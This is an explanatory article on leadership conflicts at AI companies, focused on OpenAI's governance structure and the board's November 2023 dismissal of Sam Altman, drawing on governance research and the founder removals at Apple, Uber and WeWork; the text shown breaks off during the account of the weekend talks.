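# Board crises and leadership conflicts at AI companies

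## What a board does, and how OpenAI was governed before November 2023

Leadership conflicts at AI companies are disputes over who should run them and who gets to decide. The best known was at OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later. Stability AI, which makes image generators, has also had a leadership conflict, and some founders have left other companies after a dispute to start rival labs. In all these cases, it helps to distinguish the legal right to decide who leads a company from the practical ability to make that decision last.

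The legal right usually belongs to a board of directors, the group required by law to oversee a company or nonprofit. The board appoints the chief executive, evaluates their performance, approves the biggest decisions and can dismiss the chief executive if it loses confidence, but it doesn't run the organization day to day. Many directors have full-time jobs elsewhere, and most of what they know about the organization comes from the managers they are supposed to oversee.

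Directors owe fiduciary duties, the obligations of anyone who looks after something on another's behalf. The duty of care requires them to pay attention and inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the organization's interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary company, directors owe these duties to the corporation and its shareholders, and the shareholders can vote them out. OpenAI's investors had no such vote, as Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis.

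They had no vote because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and a nonprofit has no owners. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, described the duties of a nonprofit's directors to a jury in May 2026, at the trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he testified that directors owe a nonprofit fidelity to its mission as well as care and loyalty, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among their most important responsibilities. He said dismissal is appropriate if they conclude that the chief executive isn't advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, so his criticisms of OpenAI should be treated with caution, but his general account of a nonprofit board's role is standard.

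A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors answer mainly to the state. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, relied on this point in an open letter reminding the attorneys general who supervise the charity that they had authority over the board's decisions.

OpenAI's stated purpose was also unusually broad. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, the company said its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. Directors still owed the ordinary duties to the corporation too, so the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) asked what loyalty could mean for them. Two directors could disagree in good faith about whether humanity needed OpenAI to raise billions and stay ahead of its rivals or to slow down, and the Charter's wording would not settle which of them was being loyal.

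### The nonprofit and the company beneath it

OpenAI's founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware on December 8, 2015. The founding papers, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator, describe a corporation with no stock. Its property belonged permanently to its charitable purposes, and no director, officer or private person could take a share of its income. Its purpose was to fund research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit.

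As a charity, OpenAI could take donations but couldn't sell shares, and by 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced a new business arm, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit that each agreed to in advance, and anything above the limit went to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the limit was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI justified this high limit by the risk and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

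OpenAI LP was a partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board. Its investors and employees were limited partners, entitled to a share of the proceeds but not to run the business. They all signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result, and OpenAI printed this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of the board's directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the partners' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

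By 2023 the structure had more layers, with the nonprofit at the top, a holding company owned by employees and investors below it, and the capped-profit business, by then called OpenAI Global, LLC, at the bottom. The holding company owned most of OpenAI Global, and Microsoft had a minority stake. Fortune (2023), citing a map of the structure from late 2022, reported that the nonprofit had full governance rights over the holding company. According to The Information's *OpenAI CEO Says Company Could Become Benefit Corporation* (2024), direct investors other than Microsoft included LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's foundation, the venture firm Khosla Ventures, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the University of Michigan. Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund had bought shares from employees or earlier investors. The nonprofit also had a financial stake.

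After these restructurings, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for one of the entities through which people held their stakes, still carried a similar warning on its cover: the duty to the mission takes precedence over any obligation to generate a profit, the company "may never make a profit", and it is free to put all its cash back into research. Shareholders in a listed company who disagree with the board can vote against the directors or sell their shares, but holders of these interests had no vote on the directors and could not transfer their interests or withdraw without the company's consent.

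Microsoft had invested billions but had no seat on the board either. According to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, an investor of that size would normally get one, but a board guided by a mission did not have to give its backers any say. Microsoft did have influence through its contracts. In October 2025, OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept control of the business, though in a new form.

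Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in November 2018, found this arrangement attractive. In video testimony at the 2026 trial, she called it "structured to resist pressure from investors", The Mendocino Voice reported, but added that it depended on the organization's leaders keeping the board informed. The structure removed the shareholders, who in an ordinary company also monitor management, and did not replace them, so the directors had to rely largely on the chief executive for information about the business. This is why the board later gave such weight to its complaint that Altman had not been candid with it.

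### How a majority could remove a director without notice

The bylaws, the corporation's internal rules, date from January 2016 and are among the papers in OpenAI's registration. The provision that mattered in 2023 depends on the legal distinction between members and directors. Many nonprofits have members, who elect the board much as shareholders do in a company. At OpenAI the directors were the only members, so the same few people had two legal roles, with different procedures for each.

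As members, the directors had the exclusive right to elect and remove directors, and they could remove one "with or without cause". They could do so without a meeting or prior notice if a majority of all the directors signed a written consent. The director being removed counted toward the total number of directors but didn't have to know about the document.

The same people faced stricter rules when they acted as a board. A special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice by telephone or electronic message, or four days' notice by post. The board could act in writing without a meeting only if every director signed.

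The board decides whether to dismiss a chief executive, because the chief executive is an officer of the corporation and officers serve at the board's pleasure. A majority of OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman without giving him two days' warning or asking for his signature, because they were also the corporation's members. Acting as members, they could first remove Altman and any ally from the board without notice. The remaining directors would then be the entire board and could dismiss him as chief executive by signing a unanimous document.

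The 2016 bylaws allowed at most seven directors, but OpenAI's own list from March 2019 has eight names, so the directors must have amended the bylaws by then or ignored them. Other clauses may have changed too, though what happened in November 2023 is consistent with the 2016 removal rule. Only the members could amend the bylaws, which left the directors in charge of the rules for their own removal.

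### From nine directors to six

At the start of November 2023, OpenAI had six directors. Three were employees who had helped found the organization: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside: McCauley; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that a majority of the board was independent, which was true of the four remaining directors but not of the previous six, half of whom were employees.

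A year earlier, the board had nine members. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber reconstructed the changes from tax filings and archived web pages. Hoffman left in early 2023. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, resigned on March 23 for unknown reasons. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, resigned on July 13 to run for president.

Hoffman said he left the board to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, having co-founded another AI company, Inflection AI. *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (Semafor, 2023) cites people familiar with the matter who said that Altman had asked him to leave and was adamant about it. Neither man commented. If this account is right, Altman initiated the first of the departures that shrank the board before it dismissed him.

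D'Angelo, like Hoffman, had a competing interest. He was building Poe, a chat platform that partly relied on OpenAI's technology and partly competed with it. Loeber thought he should have resigned when he started on it, but Foley & Lardner saw no apparent conflict of interest in the board's decision. Loeber has a point by the standard that Hoffman had publicly applied to himself. D'Angelo's resignation would also have given employees a majority, with three of the five remaining directors.

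The table sets out what each departure did to the vote. "The four" are D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner, who dismissed Altman in November.

| Board in 2022–2023 | Directors | Outsiders | Employees | Votes needed | Enough with the four alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the departures | 9 | 6 | 3 | 5 | No |
| After Hoffman left | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 | No |
| After Zilis left | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
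| After Hurd left | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Yes |

Loeber argued that the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. One extra vote would not have blocked it, because four votes are a majority of seven as well as of six. But an extra director might have talked the others out of it or warned Altman. Semafor argued that Hoffman's stature and experience of management disputes might have stopped the move.

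In one respect the smaller board was safer for Altman. He and Brockman needed three more directors to block a removal on a board of nine, but only one on a board of six. Sutskever, a fellow founder and employee, was the obvious candidate. Removing Altman took four votes, so the three outsiders couldn't do it without an insider. Since neither Altman nor Brockman was going to vote for it, the outsiders needed Sutskever.

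Semafor's sources said Altman sought to add directors in the months before his dismissal, but the empty seats stayed unfilled. According to The New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023), the directors disagreed for months about whom to appoint, and Altman and the board had been bickering for more than a year. The voting rule helps explain the deadlock. Electing a director took a majority, so when all six directors voted, a candidate needed four votes and any three directors could block an appointment. On a board of seven, a group of three that gained one reliable ally would have the four votes to elect and remove whomever it liked. The sitting directors stayed in office during the dispute because, under the 2016 bylaws, a director served until a successor was elected.

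The three-against-three split reflects the directors' jobs, not necessarily how they voted. Sutskever, for example, was an employee but had come to doubt Altman's honesty. Still, a quarrel over a single seat could become serious because each side was one vote short of a majority. The New York Times also reported that Altman had moved to push out one director, Toner, over a research paper that he considered critical of OpenAI. Removing her would have taken the votes of the three employees and one outsider. The employees would then have been a majority of the remaining five directors, able to fill every vacancy without anyone else's vote.

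On November 17, 2023, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board, saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Over the next few days, investors pressed for his return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 employees, nearly the whole staff and eventually including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. By November 22, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back as chief executive, though without a board seat, and only D'Angelo, of the four directors who had dismissed him, stayed on the board.

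## Formal authority and effective power: governance research and earlier founder removals

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but their decision lasted only five days. Economists had long studied the difference between holding a right and being able to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls "the right to decide" formal authority and "the effective control over decisions" real authority. In one of its examples, top executives dominate the board that formally outranks them, but often approve whatever their own divisions send up.

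Effective power, the ability to make a decision hold against opposition, is broader than real authority. A chief executive can have real authority simply by knowing more than the directors. Effective power can also come from other people's willingness to quit or withhold money if the chief executive leaves. Aghion and Tirole's model concerns knowledge, as did the OpenAI board's complaint about Altman.

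### Why a board that knows little decides little

Aghion and Tirole's model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who works for the principal. Their first example of such a pair is a board and its management. The two can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at the start, but at least one would be a disaster for the board and at least one for the chief executive, so neither wants to pick blindly. Each can work to find out what the projects are worth. The board succeeds with probability E and the chief executive with probability e, and whoever succeeds learns everything, while whoever fails learns nothing.

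There are then three possible outcomes:

- With probability E, the board knows enough to choose the project it prefers, whatever the chief executive wants.
- With probability (1 − E)e, only the chief executive knows. The board approves the chief executive's proposal, because overruling it would mean guessing.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither knows, and nothing happens.

If the board learns enough to judge a decision with probability E, and the chief executive does with probability e, the chief executive decides in practice with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose that part-time directors learn enough to judge one major decision in five (E = 0.2) and a full-time chief executive learns enough to judge nine in ten (e = 0.9). Although the board keeps all its legal rights, the chief executive then decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time and the board 20%. In the remaining 8% of cases, nothing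 happens.

How much this matters depends on how often the two sides want the same thing. Aghion and Tirole measure this agreement with α, which in the simplest version of their model is the chance that both prefer the same project. If α is 0.7, the board approves something other than its own first choice in 0.3 × 72%, or about 22%, of all decisions. If α is 0.95, the figure is below 4%.

The board's payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E), where B is the value to the board of its preferred project and g(E) is the cost of the effort it takes to be informed. The board does best by investigating until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − αe)B. With e = 0.9, this is 0.37B when α is 0.7 but only 0.145B when α is 0.95. Directors who trust an able chief executive therefore have much less reason to check. The model assumes that the board knows α, but real directors have to estimate it, largely from what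 the chief executive tells them. If they overestimate it, they will investigate too little to discover their mistake.

But more checking can reduce the chief executive's effort, because there is less point in developing a good proposal if the directors are likely to overrule it. A board may therefore keep its distance on purpose. Aghion and Tirole also describe how a board can lose control without meaning to. Directors may have too much to oversee or too little time before a decision, or each may leave the work to the others. They note that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have little choice but to approve the annual report.

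The model also implies that the better a chief executive knows the business, the less reason there is to be open with the board. Suppose the chief executive can give the board information that makes it easier to investigate. If the board becomes informed, it picks its own favorite project, which is worth a fraction β of what the chief executive's favorite would be worth to the chief executive. If the board stays ignorant, the chief executive gets the favorite with probability e. Sharing the information therefore benefits the chief executive only if β is greater than e. For the chief executive with e = 0.9, the board's choice would have to be worth more than 90% of the chief executive's own choice. The model leaves out law, conscience and the risk of dismissal for concealment, which are all reasons to share information.

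The model's basic version also leaves out resignation, because no decision in it makes the agent worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole say that quitting becomes relevant once the principal's choice can impose a large loss on the agent. A dismissal imposes such a loss on the chief executive, and sometimes on the staff and investors.

### Leaving, complaining and bargaining

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organization can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Shareholders can sell their shares or vote against the directors, and employees can resign or petition. Loyalty makes people try voice for longer before they leave.

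Hirschman argued that exit and voice affect each other. A complaint carries more weight when the people making it could leave. But if leaving is too easy, those who care most about the organization may go first, and few critics remain. OpenAI's staff combined voice with the threat of exit in their letter to the board.

How believable an exit threat is depends on the outside option, meaning what the people making the threat would get if they left. Engineers with an equally good job waiting can make a serious threat. Investors can't easily take back money they have already handed over, so their threat is weak until the company needs more money.

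Chief executives can also bargain over who sits on the board. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how directors could monitor a chief executive who had helped choose them. In their model, the chief executive and the existing directors negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who will fill vacant seats. The chief executive's bargaining power depends on how able the directors think he or she is compared with possible successors. After a run of good results, directors doubt that they could find anyone as good, so they accept new members who are friendlier to the chief executive and less inclined to investigate. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a successful chief executive obtains a lower E. After bad results, bargaining power shifts back to the board.

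Hermalin and Weisbach's 2003 survey, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, drew eight predictions from the model and reported strong evidence for five. These included that boards replace chief executives who perform poorly more often, that independent boards react more strongly to poor performance, and that boards become less independent the longer a chief executive stays.

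The last of these proved true, but the effect was very small. Graham, Kim and Leary (2019), in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, assembled 87,734 yearly observations of American listed companies from 1918 to 2011, covering more than 16,000 chief executives. They found that the independent share of the board fell by an average of 0.14 percentage points for each year a chief executive stayed. At that rate, a board of ten would take about 70 years to replace one independent director with a dependent one. The decline was steeper after strong results, as Hermalin and Weisbach would expect, but it disappeared after 2002, when the American stock exchanges began to require majority-independent boards. After that, long-serving chief executives became more likely to be made chair, which suggests that they still bargained, but for the chair rather than a less independent board.

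Graham and colleagues also found that when chief executives died in office, share prices did about 3% better if the executive was a founder, had served for a long time or also chaired the board. The opposite would be expected if powerful chief executives owed their position to rare ability. Investors apparently thought that some of these executives had held on to their jobs for too long.

Averages from large listed companies may greatly understate how sharp bargaining can be on a board as small as OpenAI's, which was not bound by stock exchange rules.

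### How often boards dismiss chief executives

Boards rarely dismiss chief executives outright. *The Cost of Entrenchment* (The Fiscal Times, 2011) reports that boards fired about 2% of Fortune 500 chief executives a year. Recent figures are similar. The Conference Board, a business research group, counted 49 forced departures at Russell 3000 companies in 2024 and 55 in 2025, according to Sunny K S's *Jensen Huang Is Out at Nvidia. How do you fire a founder?* (2026), which was written before Nvidia took Huang back. Those departures made up about one in seven of all changes of chief executive.

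Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, asked whether such a rate is too low. In the model, directors learn about a chief executive's ability over time and weigh the benefit of a replacement against the cost of a dismissal. The model matches the observed rate only if the average board behaves as if a replacement costs shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor concluded that most of this figure reflects entrenchment, the directors' own reluctance to act, rather than a real cost to shareholders. Without entrenchment, shareholder value would be 3% higher, other things being equal. Taylor added that shareholders might have accepted a friendly board to attract a talented chief executive, so some entrenchment could be part of a reasonable bargain.

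This calculation is difficult because companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive. In *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2020) therefore ignored the official reasons for departures. They studied 2,727 changes of chief executive at 2,977 American companies, in data from 1993 to 2011. They assumed that departures at the best-performing companies had nothing to do with poor results and used the departure rate at those companies as a baseline. They attributed any excess at weaker companies to performance.

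In one of their estimates, the chance of a departure was 7.69% a year in the best-performing tenth of companies and 18.73% in the worst-performing tenth. After a small correction for chief executives who would have left anyway, the excess is (18.73 − 7.69) / (100 − 7.69), or about 12% a year. Across all companies, they estimated that poor performance caused between 38% and 55% of departures, about twice the share that earlier researchers had classified as forced. If they are right, many "retirements" were actually dismissals, so Taylor's $200 million is probably too high.

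Earlier research had found that boards seldom fire founders, and Jenter and Lewellen confirmed that openly forced departures are less common among them. Under this method, however, founders were at least as likely as other chief executives to leave because of bad results. Boards gave the most weight to results from the last three or four years, so a founder can't rely for long on older successes.

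None of this explains much about a chief executive like Altman, whose company was doing extremely well. Sunny K S counted 1,983 cases in a database of American dismissals from 1992 to 2023. Researchers had attributed only 226 of them, about 11%, to legal, conduct or policy concerns, and the rest to performance. A board that dismisses a successful chief executive over conduct can't point to bad results, so it has to persuade people in some other way.

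### What happens when investors replace a founder

At startups, founders lose the top job much more often. *The Founder's Dilemma* (Harvard Business Review, 2008), by the management scholar Noam Wasserman, reported on 212 American startups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half the founders were no longer chief executive by the time the company was three years old, and fewer than a quarter led their company to a stock market listing.

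In *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), Wasserman followed 202 internet companies and found that a founder's risk of replacement rose after the company finished developing its product and after it raised money from outside investors. He described the pattern in a talk published as STVP's *When Founders Are Replaced* (2024) as "Your success has bred your demise." Once the product is finished, the company needs someone who can sell it and manage a larger organization, and a funding round often gives investors more board seats.

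Founders can refuse to give up control, but their companies then seem to be worth less. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) studied 6,130 American startups and defined two levels of founder control: keeping the chief executive's job and keeping a majority of the board. Each level was associated with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower. Part of this association may run the other way, since founders of unpromising companies can easily keep control when nobody wants to invest. One of Wasserman's examples is Lew Cirne, founder of the software company Wily Technology, who gave investors three of its five board seats. They replaced Cirne with a professional manager, who sold the company for $375 million. Cirne made sure to keep control of the board at his next company.

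The effect of the replacement itself is harder to establish, because investors may step in when a company is already in trouble. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2018) looked for changes in the replacement rate that were unrelated to how startups were doing. They used changes in how strictly states enforce noncompete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor. Stricter enforcement leaves fewer experienced managers free to move, so investors have more trouble finding someone to take over from a founder. Fourteen states changed their rules between 1995 and 2016, some making enforcement stricter and others loosening it.

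About 15% of the 11,929 startups in the data replaced at least one founder. In a simple comparison, these companies did worse. But when Ewens and Marx used only the variation in founder replacement that came from changes in noncompete law, replacing a founder made a stock market listing or an attractive sale more likely. The benefit was larger when the founder left the company altogether. Their method depends on noncompete rules affecting startups only through founder replacement, which is doubtful because the rules also affect whom a startup can hire at every level. Ewens also advised and invested in the firm that provided the data.

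Other research is less encouraging. Thompson and Chen (2015), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, studied 4,172 Danish startups. Companies that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, but the survivors among them grew considerably faster, so Thompson and Chen describe replacement as more of a gamble. Wang (2019), in *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance*, found that young British companies did worse after losing senior managers. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, found that employees who join in a startup's first year, as well as its founders, are critical to its performance.

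These results are compatible. Investors may well gain by replacing a founder who manages poorly, provided that the people who know how to do the work stay. Ewens and Marx mention the risk that these people will follow the founder out. That risk should be greater where knowledge is scarce and mostly in people's heads. Eckhardt, Junkunc and Li (2018) found that founders were more likely to keep the chief executive's job when the top team had more specialized technical knowledge.

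### Shares with extra votes

Some founders protect themselves with dual-class shares. Most listed companies give every share one vote, but a dual-class company also has a second type of share, usually for founders and early investors, that carries more votes, often ten.

If each of the founder's shares carries k votes and everyone else's carries one, the founder has a majority of the votes with more than 1/(k + 1) of the shares. That threshold is just over 9% with ten votes a share and less than 5% with twenty. Mark Zuckerberg has long held most of the votes at Meta with less than a fifth of its shares.

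A board can dismiss a founder who has a majority of the votes, but the founder can then use those votes to replace the directors, and the new directors can reverse the decision. On paper, at least, such a founder can be permanently removed only with their own consent. Altman had no such protection and no direct stake in OpenAI.

### Steve Jobs at Apple, 1985

Jobs was Apple's co-founder and chairman and ran the division that made the Macintosh computer, but the chief executive was John Sculley, whom Jobs had helped recruit from PepsiCo in 1983. By early 1985 the Macintosh was selling badly and the two had fallen out. In April the board authorized Sculley to take the Macintosh division away from Jobs. In May, Jobs tried to organize Sculley's removal. Sculley heard about the plan and confronted him in front of Apple's senior executives, who backed Sculley. By the end of the month Jobs had lost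 all his operating responsibilities, though he kept the title of chairman.

Jobs had little voting power. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Steve Jobs* (2011), he owned about 11% of Apple, whose shares carried one vote each. Apple was publicly traded and didn't depend on a new round of investment, so no financier had the leverage to insist on his return.

Apple's employees didn't revolt in support of Jobs either. The company laid off about a fifth of them that June, which left the rest with other concerns. Jobs resigned in September to start the computer company NeXT and took five employees with him. Apple sued, and the two sides later settled.

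In this case the board's replacement was already in the job, and the other executives preferred him to Jobs. Jobs's outside option was a new company with no product, which might appeal to a few close colleagues but could not employ thousands. He stayed out for more than eleven years, until Apple bought that company, NeXT, and he returned. Apple was in serious trouble by then, so the fact that the removal lasted does not show that it was wise.

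### Travis Kalanick at Uber, 2017

Kalanick was in a much stronger position at the ride-hailing company Uber. He and two early colleagues held shares with extra votes, and in 2016 he gained the right to fill three new board seats. But early in 2017, a former engineer publicly described sexual harassment at the company. By June, Uber had fired more than 20 employees after an investigation, and Kalanick had gone on leave.

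On June 20, five investors led by the venture firm Benchmark sent a letter demanding Kalanick's resignation. The New York Times reported that they owned more than a quarter of the stock and, because some of it carried extra votes, had about 40% of the voting power. They could not remove him by themselves, but Uber was losing billions of dollars and would need investors' confidence to raise more money or list its shares. Kalanick resigned that day after hours of argument but kept his seat on the board.

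More than 1,000 employees, less than a tenth of the staff, then signed a petition to bring him back in an operating role. They did not threaten to leave. In Hirschman's terms this was voice without exit, and the board could safely ignore it.

Investor pressure removed Kalanick in a day in June, but it took another seven months to make sure that he couldn't reverse it. In August, Benchmark sued him to take back his right to the three seats, and in September he filled two of them without consulting the other directors. In October the board responded with a plan to abolish the extra votes and add more directors, tied to a large investment by the Japanese group SoftBank. That deal closed in January 2018. By then Uber had a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and Kalanick no longer had the power to remove him.

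### Adam Neumann at WeWork, 2019

Neumann, the co-founder of the office-rental company WeWork, had the strongest legal position of the three. When WeWork published its plans for a stock market listing in August 2019, his shares carried 20 votes each and gave him a majority of the votes, so he could replace any director who opposed him.

SoftBank, which had invested more than $10 billion, had valued WeWork at $47 billion that January. Investors who read the listing documents were appalled by the losses and by Neumann's private dealings with the company, and the likely valuation fell below $20 billion. WeWork had been counting on cash from the listing and from a $6 billion loan that depended on it. Without new funding, the company would run out of money within months.

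SoftBank and several directors pressed Neumann to resign. On September 24 he agreed to step down as chief executive and to cut his votes to three per share, which ended his voting majority. In October, SoftBank took control with a rescue package. It offered to buy up to about $970 million of Neumann's shares and promised him a $185 million consulting fee. He also left the board.

WeWork's staff had little reason to want Adam Neumann back. Many held shares or options that had lost most of their value, and thousands were about to lose their jobs. When a group of them organized in November, they asked for fair severance pay and a say in the company's future.

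Neumann could have used his votes to stay, but he would have been running a company with no money, and his own shares would have lost most of their remaining value. His exit settlement was large because he still had legal control to give up. Jobs, who had no such control, got nothing comparable. After SoftBank withdrew the offer for the shares in 2020, Neumann no longer had the votes to put pressure on it and had to sue. They settled the following year.

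### When a removal should hold

All three removals held, so they can't show on their own what makes one fail, but together with the theory they suggest what a board needs.

A board that wants to remove a founder needs a majority that the founder can't take away. If the founder can replace directors or fill empty seats, the board has to change those rules or buy the founder out, as happened at Uber and WeWork. OpenAI's directors were safer in this respect because nobody outside the board could remove them.

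Effective power requires money, or at least no opposition from those who provide it. At WeWork, this condition was decisive and outweighed a majority of the votes. A company with plenty of cash can put up with angry investors for a while, but one that soon needs another round of funding can't, which makes its investors' threat to leave stronger.

For a founder's removal to succeed, the staff must be unwilling or unable to follow the founder. They may dislike the founder, as some of Uber's did, or have nowhere to go, as at Apple. The worst case for a board is a united workforce with a believable offer of jobs elsewhere, especially if the company's main asset is what those people know. Employees who own shares have a reason to stay if they think the company will do well under new leadership, but a strong reason to fight the board if they think the removal will make their shares worthless.

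Removing a founder is easier with a successor ready, because the founder's bargaining power depends on how good the alternatives look. Apple had a successor in place. Uber managed for two months without a chief executive, so a successor is probably not essential when investors are determined and staff aren't threatening to leave.

Finally, the board has to be able to explain its decision. Directors may have spent months learning of reasons to distrust a chief executive, but the staff and investors whose support they need haven't. Those people are much like the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model, and tend to follow whoever they already trust, which at a successful company is usually the founder. Uber's scandals and WeWork's failed listing were public, so the people pushing for a change had little to explain. A board acting on private evidence has to share enough of it, quickly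 enough, to change people's minds before they commit to supporting the chief executive.

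## The five days from dismissal to return at OpenAI

On Thursday, November 16, 2023, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, bases this date on evidence from Musk's trial. The four acted by written consent, so they didn't have to hold a meeting or warn Altman.

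The directors told Murati that night. She had less than 24 hours to prepare, according to court filings reviewed by GeekWire. The directors did not consult Microsoft. Sutskever explained the secrecy under oath in October 2025, in testimony published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had written a 52-page memo criticizing Altman but sent it only to the three outside directors. If Altman had learned of the discussions, Sutskever said, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

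The directors could instead have called a meeting with two days' notice and heard Altman's side, or put him on leave during an investigation. Either would have given him time to win over one of the four, and they needed all four votes. But keeping the plan secret also prevented them from finding out how the staff, the other executives or Microsoft would react. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way". He had worked with them for almost eight years, so the three outside directors were unlikely to have a better idea. He also called the process rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

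### Friday: the announcement and the first resignations

At about noon Pacific time on Friday, the board told Altman on a video call that he had been fired. He was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix. The directors had signed the document dismissing him before the call.

Accounts differ on how much warning Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, got. GeekWire reported that Murati called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. The Information, citing a person with direct knowledge, reported that Microsoft heard five to ten minutes before the news became public. Either way, Microsoft had little time to ask questions before it had to respond in public.

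In OpenAI's announcement, the board said that after a "deliberative review process" it had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid" with it, which had made its job harder. The directors gave no example and did not describe the review. They wrote much more about Murati, whom they called "uniquely qualified", and said they expected a "seamless transition".

This was when the board first lost control of events. It had publicly accused a famous chief executive of something close to dishonesty without giving people any way to judge the accusation. Theories spread on social media within hours. On Saturday, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo obtained by Axios that malfeasance was not the reason. That ruled out the explanation that would most easily have justified such a sudden dismissal, and the board offered no other. At the 2026 trial, Nadella testified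 that he never received a specific explanation beyond the public statement, GeekWire reported. He called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". Microsoft was a defendant in the case and had sided with Altman, but nobody seems to have produced a fuller explanation from the board at the time.

The board also misjudged Greg Brockman. It removed him as a director and chairman but announced that he would stay on as president and report to the new chief executive. The directors had a reason to take him off the board, since he could otherwise have blocked Altman's dismissal by refusing to sign. But they still expected him to keep working for them after they had dismissed his closest colleague. He quit that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), citing The Information, reported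 that three more people left the same day, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

The whole company met at 2 p.m., between the announcement and these resignations. Murati told staff that the relationship with Microsoft was stable and that Nadella and Scott had "utmost confidence" in OpenAI, people with knowledge of the meeting told The Information. Sutskever defended the dismissal and denied that it was a hostile takeover, but gave no details. Over the weekend, Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign.

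### An interim chief who did not back the board

Murati, whom the board had picked as interim chief executive, was the person best placed to explain its decision to the staff. Sutskever testified in his deposition that most or all of the screenshots in his memo had come from her, and that he had not checked her information with the other people involved. A detailed public explanation would therefore have drawn heavily on her evidence and might have exposed her as its source.

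Toner testified at the trial that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced them, Field reports. Murati said she didn't want to serve as interim chief unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, according to Toner. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", since legitimizing the decision was largely up to her.

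Murati gave a different account, testifying that her concerns about Altman were "completely management related". She supported his return because she feared the company could become unstable without him, according to the Free Press Journal. The two accounts can be reconciled, since someone can document complaints about a boss and still not want him fired without warning. The directors seem to have taken her complaints as support for a dismissal, and they told her only after they had decided. Had they asked earlier whether she would defend the decision to staff, they could have chosen a different interim CEO or waited.

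### The weekend talks

The board was soon talking to Altman again. At 7:42 a.m. on Saturday, less than 20 hours after the video call, Nadella texted Altman to ask if he was free, and Altman replied that he was on a call with the board, according to GeekWire.

It isn't clear how close the directors came to reinstating Altman that weekend. The Verge reported on Saturday that they had agreed in principle to resign and let him return, but had then missed a deadline to do it. In a text to Murati, Altman complained that the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". But in a statement on Sunday, the directors defended the dismissal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". The directors may not all have wanted the same thing. Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", which suggests that D'Angelo was exploring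 a deal the others had not accepted.

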